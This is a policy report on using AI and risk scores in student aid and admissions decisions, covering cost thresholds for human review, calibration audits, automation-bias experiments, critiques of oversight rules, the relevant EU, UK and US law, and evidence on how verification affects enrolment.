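*p* < *k* / *A* = 50 / 5,000 = 1%

Refusing automatically is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*R* < *k*, so

*p* > 1 − *k* / *R* = 1 − 50 / 20,000 = 99.75%

A person should review any application that the software gives between a 1% and a 99.75% probability of being ineligible. The software can pay below that range and refuse above it. It has to be much surer before it refuses than before it pays, because a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment.

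Real reviewers make mistakes. If they get a share *e* of cases wrong, whether or not the applicant is eligible, a review costs

*k* + *e*[(1 − *p*)*R* + *pA*]

Comparing this with the cost of each automatic decision gives two new limits. The college should pay automatically if

*p* < (*k* + *eR*) / (*A* + *e*(*R* − *A*))

and refuse automatically if

*p* > ((1 − *e*)*R* − *k*) / (*R* − *e*(*R* − *A*))

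| Reviewers' error rate | Pay automatically below | Refuse automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 99.75% |
| 1% | 5% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 18% | 98% |
| 10% | 32% | 97% |
| 20% | 51% | 94% |

If reviewers have a 5% error rate, review is worth its cost only when an applicant's chance of being ineligible is between about 18% and 98%. For an applicant with a 10% chance, paying without a review costs $500 on average, while a review costs $975 because the reviewer might wrongly refuse someone who is probably eligible. If these reviewers checked every approval in the pool of 10,000, they would refuse about 475 genuine students whom the software had approved.

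Reviewer accuracy matters far more here than the price of a review. Doubling the price to $100 would barely move the limits, with the lower one rising from 18% to 19%. But if the extra $50 paid for enough time to halve the reviewers' error rate, the total expected cost for an applicant with a 50% chance of being ineligible would fall from $675 to about $410.

Review can also delay the grant. If the delay costs an eligible student $500, review is worthwhile only for applicants with at least a 10% chance of being ineligible, instead of 1%, even if the reviewer is perfect. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of review that can differ from case to case. A college could use a higher figure in the week before fees are due.

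### Confidence and actual error rates

Like the basic cost rule, these limits work only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

College staff can get a probability from a language model by asking it to state one, by using the probability it assigned to the word "ineligible" when it wrote its answer, or by asking the same question 20 times and counting how often it gives each answer. The repeated answers measure how consistent the model is, and it can be consistent even when it is wrong.

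The test is the same for all three methods. The college takes a random sample of files for which it has established the right answer, groups them by the model's probability and compares each group with the truth. Here is a hypothetical result for 1,000 files:

| Model's probability that the applicant is ineligible | Files | Actually ineligible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 14 (2%) | 1 point |
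| 50% | 200 | 80 (40%) | 10 points |
| 99% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 9 points |

Expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of files. Here it is only 3.6 percentage points, but with a refusal limit of 98%, the college would automatically refuse all 100 applicants in the bottom row, ten of whom are eligible. The harm would be $200,000. Sending all 100 to reviewers who err in 5% of cases would cost about $37,500, including the cost of their mistakes.

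A college should therefore check most closely the groups that the software would decide alone. By the rule of three, it would need about 1,200 audited refusals with no errors to support the 99.75% limit, and about 190 to support the 98% limit. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. For essays, it can test only whether the model correctly predicts its own agreement with a trained reader.

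### Risk scores and specific flags

A reviewer given only a probability knows which file to open but not what might be wrong with it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates an alternative for SNAP, the US food benefit, in which AI reads each case before payment and flags a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, so they have a strong reason to find errors early.

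The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%. Reviewing cases in order of risk score brought 25 of them below 6%, using AI flags alone brought 19, and combining the two brought 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. The simulation generated its flags from errors that auditors had already recorded, so no AI read any case files. The combination stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, but a college would still need to test a real tool.

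In the study, AI could flag a wrongly typed wage but not a job that the applicant never mentioned. A person who reads only the same documents has the same problem. Because the data cover households that received benefits, the simulation can't show whether this kind of review would reduce wrongful refusals.

In one state that Chohlas-Wood describes, experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check a case's income and about seven and a half minutes to do a broader review. At the study's assumed $40 an hour, these checks cost $3 to $5 per case. At that rate, the $50 review in the examples above would last 75 minutes, enough time to call the student and ask for a missing document.

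### Experiments on wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people cross-checked less when they had an automated aid.

In a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

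*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest study of discrimination, and its findings were different. In summer 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had done arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

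Participants chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it rated that applicant much higher. They would have earned more by following the AI every time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, which is closer to ignoring advice than to blindly accepting it.

Although participants rejected a lot of good advice, the advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men, so their review let some of the discrimination through. They were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

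Officials may also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgement. Such reviewers will catch errors that conflict with their judgement but miss those that agree with it. The evidence is mixed, however. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that members of the Dutch public followed advice more readily when it fitted a group stereotype, but did not find this among civil servants, whom they tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal.

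Newer trials have found stronger effects than the Commission's study. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview across 1,526 scenarios. Without AI, or with an AI that showed no preference, people selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype for the job.

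One possible reason for the difference is that Wilson and colleagues matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so participants had little else to base a decision on. In the Commission's experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score. If that explanation is right, admissions staff will rely on a score most when they compare similar applicants near the cut-off, where the score is also most likely to change the outcome.

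The experiment closest to an aid office's work involved 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave them 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Caseworkers answered 49% correctly without a chatbot and 76% correctly with chatbot suggestions that were at least 96% accurate.

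Wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy from 38% to 18.5% on the questions for which the researchers had prepared one. On the easy questions, of which there were only four in this comparison, accuracy fell from 75% to 30%, so many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right alone. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

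Participants couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. Surveying staff on whether they trust a tool is therefore no substitute for measuring its errors.

Training may not stop reviewers from accepting a system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that gave doctors with AI training some erroneous advice from a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a later review, reports significant automation bias in what appears to be the same trial. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a planned follow-up that will test whether showing doctors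 the model's general accuracy and a confidence signal for each case reduces this bias.

Most of these people knew they were in a study and had no real applicant to assess. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for consisting largely of artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument. Staff might be more careful than study participants when a mistake would hurt someone, or less careful at the end of a long day.

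### Staff who corrected faulty scores

Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for the family. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were more likely to override the wrong scores than the right ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

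Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar score in 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report of possible abuse and decided whether to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also see the score, which ranged from 1 to 20 and was based on past child welfare records. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall.

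The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't, so it directly shows that the score helped staff. It could not directly test whether staff also improved on the score, because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the score decide alone. Grimon and Mills estimated this from the data and concluded that staff with the score probably did better than the score would have done alone.

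Unlike the participants in the experiments, these teams knew what the caller had just alleged, which the score did not take into account. They also understood what information the score used and discussed the case as a group. A lone aid officer who sees a rejection code and a copy of the form has none of these advantages. Discretion can also make matters worse. At DUO, staff selection widened the disparity between students of different origins.

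### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the software, and the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

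The pool of 10,000 applications illustrates the second flaw. Automatically refusing everyone flagged does about $4 million of harm, compared with $1.5 million with no screen. If reviewers catch half of the 194 wrongful refusals and never clear a fraudster, they prevent $1.94 million of harm for $23,200, which is an excellent return. But the total is still $2.1 million, so the college would do less harm without the screen. The reviewers would have to catch about two-thirds of the wrongful refusals for the screen to be worth having.

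The return on review doesn't show that the system is safe, though an administrator could easily conclude that it does. In the experiments, radiologists and caseworkers were right less than half the time after wrong advice. Their tasks were different from a college's, but a college shouldn't assume its own staff would be right two-thirds of the time.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. Avola's entry in a public register of algorithms emphasises that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may feel they have to accept a result that looks objective, and could then refuse benefits to someone entitled to them. The paper describes how this could happen but doesn't report that it has. In higher education, *Incorporate Human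 Judgment*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), advises colleges to use AI as decision support and to train administrators, but doesn't suggest a way to test whether human judgement catches errors.

Green would replace these rules with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review both the justification and the evidence.

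One could argue that Green is too pessimistic about human oversight. Staff in Allegheny County did catch faulty scores, and the child protection trial found benefits from a tool that left people in charge. If an agency had to prove that oversight works before trying a tool, it might never collect the evidence, and families would be left with unaided staff, who did worse in the trial. A small trial before full use would address most of this concern.

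The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts that human oversight often fails, including in its own experiment, where people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations. But it also gives examples of success, and concludes that the law should require tests of oversight. Green similarly demands evidence, but is generally doubtful about what the tests would find.

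Legal scholars offer a different defence in *Better together*, linking human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to the correction of bias. A student who has lost a grant may want to explain the circumstances to someone who can understand them, and to have a named person answer for the decision. These are good reasons to involve a person even if that person catches few errors, but they don't justify telling students that the review protects them from mistakes.

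Green seems right that requiring human review is weak protection by itself. But the evidence doesn't support giving up on reviewers, because their performance varies so much with the information they have and the conditions they work under. A college can measure how well its own reviewers do and change those conditions.

### What makes a review effective

Reviewers need enough time to disagree. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, *Green*). If a college gives its staff 100 hours to check 464 refusals, each student gets about 13 minutes. Time alone may not be enough, though. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with a chatbot's suggestion and 38 seconds without one, so the suggestion apparently didn't prompt them to check further.

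Reviewers also need evidence that the system didn't have. Someone who only rereads the form can spot a misapplied rule but can't tell that the tax data are out of date. Before a refusal becomes final, the reviewer could call the student, explain what looks wrong and ask for a document that would settle it.

Reviewers need the authority to override the AI as well as a button for doing so. Participants in the European Commission's study said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to reject the AI's advice. The college should check samples of approvals as well as overrides, so that staff have no reason to prefer approving. It should also tell reviewers how their cases turned out, which the same participants said they rarely learned.

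Reviewers should record a first judgement before seeing the score. Many of the caseworkers who followed a wrong suggestion on an easy question would have answered correctly alone, and writing down their answer first would at least have made them notice the conflict. The record also lets the college check how often reviewers change their judgement after seeing the score, and whether the new judgement is better. Recording a judgement first takes longer than approving a recommendation, so a college might require it for all refusals and a random sample of awards.

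Deciding some cases without the software's help may also keep reviewers in practice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that automation can cause the people who make the final decision to rely on it too much and lose skill. An officer who has seen only the software's exceptions for three years may no longer know what an ordinary file looks like.

The college can test whether reviewers catch errors by adding files for invented applicants to the normal queue, some with wrong recommendations and some with correct ones. The correct ones are needed because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch all the planted errors. The college knows the right answer for every test file, and no real student is affected. Staff should know that the college does this, but not which files are tests.

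If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. That isn't quite enough to show that they meet the two-thirds needed in the example above. Catching 150 of 200 would be enough, because the interval would narrow to about 69% to 80%. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones, and fairly rare. In the radiology experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and people may behave differently when only one file in a hundred contains an error. A college that plants few errors each week will need several months to reach 200, and until then it should not rely on reviewers to catch mistakes in refusals.

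## What the law requires

None of the main laws on automated decisions expressly requires a college to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Several of them still give the reviewer a decisive role. In the EU, the UK and California, a decision can escape some or all of the rules if a person was meaningfully involved in it. In Colorado, students will be able to ask for a person after a refusal. Some of these laws did not yet apply in December 2026:

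| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems in education and public benefits | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, section 80 | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| California rules on automated decisions | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
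| US rules on refused credit, and constitutional due process | In force |

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Norway applies it too. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The UK used to have a very similar rule, which the law firm Freshfields describes as largely prohibiting such decisions. European regulators' guidance gives university admissions as an example of a significant decision, and refusing a grant would almost certainly count too.

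There are three exceptions. An organisation can automate the decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can at least ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't list them.

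A public student finance agency will usually need the legal exception. Dutch law, for example, lets public bodies automate decisions they need to make to meet their legal duties, unless the decision is based on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person. Software could therefore apply a grant formula to a Dutch student's income but could not refuse the student a grant because of a risk score.

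### A student refused aid on a score

The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA, a credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't have explained a score that it hadn't calculated. Agencies and colleges often make a similar argument when they say that their software only produces a score and a person decides.

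Suppose a foundation buys scores that predict whether bursary applicants will finish their courses. It refuses anyone who scores below 60, and an employee signs each refusal without opening the file. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the scoring company has probably made an automated decision, so it needs one of the three exceptions. If employees read every file and gave bursaries to a third of the applicants below 60, the company could more easily argue that the score only supported the foundation's decisions. The court didn't say how often a client must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

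The ruling concerned a score used to decide on a contract, and a public grant isn't normally a contract. But the court ruled as it did to avoid a gap in protection, and a student refused a public grant would face the same gap if the ruling didn't cover grants.

The student can also ask why the score was 57. In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which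 weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

A good explanation for the student might be that two dropped courses took eight points off the score, which would otherwise have been 65. A student who never dropped a course would then know that the company had the wrong data. An explanation wouldn't help a student whose data were correct but whose prediction was wrong.

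If a person really decides, Article 22 does not apply. The student can still obtain their data, including the score, and correct factual errors. The organisation must also treat people fairly. The Dutch regulator found DUO's selection of students unlawful because it discriminated, even though staff chose whom to visit.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers human decisions too, if they rely on AI. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to determine admission to an educational institution at any level. It does the same for systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Systems that assess creditworthiness, which could include those used for private student loans, are also high-risk.

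It isn't certain that student aid counts as an essential benefit, because the Act doesn't mention it. A means-tested grant for living costs seems likely to count, but a merit scholarship from a private college doesn't. Software that only does a narrow procedural task is exempt from the high-risk duties unless it profiles people. A tool that copies grades from a transcript could therefore be exempt, but one that scores applicants' essays probably couldn't. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover the Dutch risk score, even though that score led to a government apology.

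For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

- **Accuracy.** The developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and how it measured it, in the instructions.
- **Human oversight.** The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. The college or agency must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
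- **Explanation.** A person whom a decision significantly harms can ask for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act's right to an explanation goes further than the GDPR because it can apply where a person made the final decision based on an AI output. But the Act doesn't give the student a right to have someone else review the case.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them for some systems, including those used in education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Garrigues gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The start date for the right to an explanation is less clear, because that right is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties. Until that right applies, the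 GDPR is the safer basis for a student's request for an explanation.

The delay was partly meant to allow time to prepare technical standards that turn the legal requirements into concrete processes, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay only gives the EU more time and leaves excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay also leaves students without these protections for at least one more admissions cycle. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems in use before the duties start are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. If that exemption still applies, a private college has a reason to install its software before the duties start in December 2027.

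### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK had almost the same Article 22 as the EU until it passed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation can now make most significant decisions without human involvement if it tells the people affected about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

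The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as data about health, disability or ethnicity. A British college could let software refuse a bursary because of family income. If the software also considered a student's medical evidence, the college would need explicit consent or a legal basis that meets stricter conditions. These restrictions matter in student finance because disability grants and claims of special circumstances often depend on health information.

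UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The new rules aren't retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a refusal from January 2026. UK courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, so a British student refused because of a score bought from an outside company has a less certain claim against that company than an EU student would. The UK data regulator began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

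### Colorado's law from January 2027

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by high-risk AI, but it never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a court challenge by xAI, an AI company, could delay the new law. As of late November, the new law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

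Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, lending and public benefits, and it applies if software "materially influences" the decision. An essay score could meet that test even if a person makes the final decision. But a tool that only summarises a file for a person to read is exempt, so the law probably wouldn't apply if an AI summary left out a student's illness and an officer refused the student as a result.

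The college must tell a refused student within 30 days, in plain language, what part the software played. The student can ask how to correct wrong data, though this doesn't cover scores or predictions, and can also ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision. The college must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute doesn't define. If a college refuses 30,000 applicants and a tenth of them ask for a review that costs $50, the total is $150,000. The college and the refused students might disagree about whether that cost is reasonable.

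The first of two larger gaps is that the law doesn't count activities related to fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification, as consequential decisions. So if a college's own fraud software locks a genuine student out of registration, this law gives the student no right to human review.

Colleges subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, can use their existing procedures for inspecting and amending records if those procedures offer a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration. But FERPA protects students who have attended the college, not applicants it has rejected, and its procedures exist to correct inaccurate records rather than to reconsider admission decisions, so it is unclear what procedure a rejected applicant could use.

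Colorado's Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of a student who applies for a full scholarship and gets half of the tuition. The school would have to name the main reasons, such as income and high school grades, and could not simply refer to its "internal standards". If a risk score was a main reason, the school would have to disclose it. A school that could not accurately explain why the software influenced the decision would break the rules.

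The draft would also help students who didn't send enough documents. The notice would have to state that documents were missing and list them, but the school wouldn't have to accept new documents until the student asked for a human review.

The department published a revised draft in October and held a public hearing on the 26th. For that hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules. Students can't sue under the new law. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give a college 60 days to fix a violation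 before taking action.

### Which colleges California's rules reach

California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law, which covers for-profit businesses, so they don't apply to the University of California or to Stanford, a nonprofit. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the law covers a business only if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. In practice, the rules apply to the larger for-profit colleges. Colorado's law covers organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

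A covered college must tell applicants before it uses the software and explain the result if they ask. It must normally also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But it doesn't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for software it uses solely to assess applicants' ability for admission, if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The regulations define education decisions as those about admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion, so scholarships seem to fall outside the definition.

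All these duties also stop applying if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the California agency simplified its definition of automated technology after broad criticism, and the new definition covers fewer activities than the earlier draft.

### Refused loans and due process

US law has long required lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a private student lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them they can ask for them. A notice that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. The duty is the same whether a person or software refused the loan. If the lender used a credit report, it must also identify the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report. Neither rule requires a person to reconsider the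 application.

Public colleges and agencies must also follow the Constitution, which bars government from taking someone's property without due process. The Supreme Court held in 1970 that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it set out three things to weigh when deciding how much process is due:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
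- the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards

This is close to the cost rule, but it doesn't use numbers. In the earlier example, reviewing every automated refusal cost far less than the harm it could prevent. On those figures, a refused student would have a strong argument that a public agency has to offer a review.

But the student first has to show that the aid counts as property, which requires a legitimate claim to it rather than a hope of receiving it. A student who already receives a grant has the strongest claim. The Supreme Court has never settled whether new applicants have one, although several appeals courts have protected applicants for benefits with fixed criteria. Those rulings could help an applicant who meets the Pell Grant rules, but they're unlikely to help someone applying for a competitive scholarship or for admission.

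Courts have applied due process to decisions made with software. In 2016 a federal court found that Idaho had violated due process by using an unreliable tool to set budgets for disabled people's care. In 2017 another federal court let Houston teachers challenge the use of secret performance scores in dismissals because the teachers had no way to check the scores. These constitutional rules don't apply to private colleges.

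### Where no right to human review exists

A refused student may still be able to use a college's own appeals procedure or a country's general rules on challenging public decisions. The laws on automated decisions, however, give no right to a human review in several common situations:

- An applicant to a private US college in a state without a law like Colorado's depends on the college's own policy.
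- A student flagged by a college's fraud software has no such right in Colorado. Federal guidance does offer an identity check to flagged FAFSA applicants whom a college has admitted or enrolled.
- An applicant to a for-profit college in California has no right to an appeal if the admissions software meets the exception.
- A student in the EU or the UK can't demand a second person under these rules if the first was meaningfully involved.

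The last case is the most awkward, because a student can lose the right to human intervention through a review that caught nothing.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

| Law | What the person needs to do or have | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, according to regulators' guidance | Authority and competence to change the decision; considers all the relevant data | Article 22 doesn't apply |
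| EU AI Act | Competence, training and authority; can understand, disregard and reverse the output | The other high-risk duties still apply |
| UK | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by how far the decision relied on profiling | The safeguards don't apply |
| Colorado | Authority and training; considers primary evidence; understands the output; doesn't default to it | The student's request for review is met |
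| California | Knows how to interpret the output; analyses it with other relevant information; can change the decision | The rules don't apply |

An aid officer might understand a risk score, spend two minutes reading it alongside the application form and have full authority to override it, yet approve 99% of the software's refusals. California would probably still count this as human involvement, so the college would owe the student nothing under the state's rules. In Colorado, the review would fall short if the officer ignored available primary evidence, such as the tax return. In the EU, relying on the score this heavily could mean that the score itself counts as the decision.

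Colorado's test is the strictest on paper. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the state's draft rules would add that the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of the first decision-maker and not that person's subordinate. The reviewer would also have to be able to work without the software's help. This requirement addresses the problem in the Los Angeles experiment, where caseworkers gave up correct answers after a chatbot suggested wrong ones. Those caseworkers understood the subject and were free to reject every suggestion, so they might well have passed California's test.

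All five tests look at the reviewer's position and conduct. None includes a minimum share of errors that the reviewer has to catch.

### Why there is no legal error limit

These laws don't set a numerical limit on the software's errors either. The EU requires "appropriate" accuracy. California's admissions exception requires the software to work for its purpose. Colorado's law has no accuracy standard, but it requires developers to disclose known limitations. US improper-payment law has a 10% threshold, but it applies to public money paid wrongly and doesn't count students who received nothing.

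There are good reasons not to set a single error limit in a statute. Under the cost rule, the right limit depends on how common fraud is, so any single figure would be too strict for some colleges and too lenient for others. It would also mean little for essays. And a college with a 2% error rate might stop improving because the law allowed 5%.

On the other hand, a word like "appropriate" lets institutions judge their own systems, and they have an incentive to count their own losses more carefully than their students'. Without a defined threshold, it is also hard for a student to prove that a system was not accurate enough, and a regulator will tend to check whether the institution has the right documents and a named reviewer, since those are easier to verify. The EU's technical standards may help by settling how to measure accuracy, but the institution would still have to decide how many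 wrongful refusals are too many.

The law could instead require each institution to set its own error limits, publish them with its reasons and audit a random sample that includes refusals. For tasks with a right answer, such as applying an aid formula, a regulator could also set a strict maximum. Raposo's complaint about excessive demands has some merit here, because audits cost money. Supporting a 0.7% limit on wrongful refusals would take an audit of about 430 files, which would cost $21,500 at $50 a file. A large university could easily afford that. Small colleges that use the same software in the same way could share an audit, although the combined result might hide a problem at one of them.

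## What wrong decisions do to students and how they are put right

A student who wins a dispute with a college can still be harmed if the result comes after fees or rent are due, or after term has started. One mistake can also lead to several harms. A student whose grant is late may borrow to enrol, run out of money by spring, and leave with debt and no degree. If the agency suspects fraud, the student may also have to find documents from years ago to prove they did nothing wrong.

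### Verification and enrolment

The best evidence on these harms comes from US verification, because so many students go through it. The federal system selected 42% to 66% of Pell-eligible students for verification each year from 2007–08 to 2017–18, according to Oster, Wiederspan and DesJardins (2020), in *A Stumbling Block on the Road to College*. Most of these checks seem to change nothing. In a small 2018 survey of 45 institutions, an average of 84% of verified applications led to no change in the student's Pell Grant, according to Ferguson's news report *Study* (2021).

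Studies in three states compared students whom the system selected with similar students whom it didn't:

| State | How researchers made the groups comparable | Difference in enrolment for selected students |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Regression, controlling for family contribution, type of college and other traits | 2.3 percentage points lower |
| Tennessee | Balancing on test scores, grades, family and aspirations | 3.8 points lower |
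| California | Balancing on the income and other figures in the original FAFSA | 0.1 points lower, which could be chance |

None of the researchers could select students at random. The Iowa result is a correlation, and it is fragile because it depends on the controls. Before Oster and her colleagues added them, selected students were 1.5 points more likely to enrol. The researchers in the other two studies aimed to estimate cause and effect, but their estimates are valid only if they balanced everything that affected both selection and enrolment.

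The California estimate is the most convincing. Gurantz and Tsai (2023), in *The impact of federal administrative burdens on college enrollment*, studied 236,245 first-time applicants who were eligible for Pell and financially dependent on their parents. They had each family's form as first submitted, including the exact income figures that the government probably used to choose whom to verify. When they applied the Iowa method to Californian data, they also found a drop, of 2.7 points. The drop disappeared when they used their own method on the same students, so at least part of the Iowa gap probably reflects who gets selected for verification.

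Their margin of error runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.9, which rules out the larger effects but not a small one. If the true fall were one point, verification would keep 1,000 of every 100,000 selected students out of public colleges. California's community colleges are also very cheap, so a student in the state who loses aid may have an affordable alternative. Among students who had listed both two-year and four-year colleges on the form, selection cut four-year enrolment by 2.7 points.

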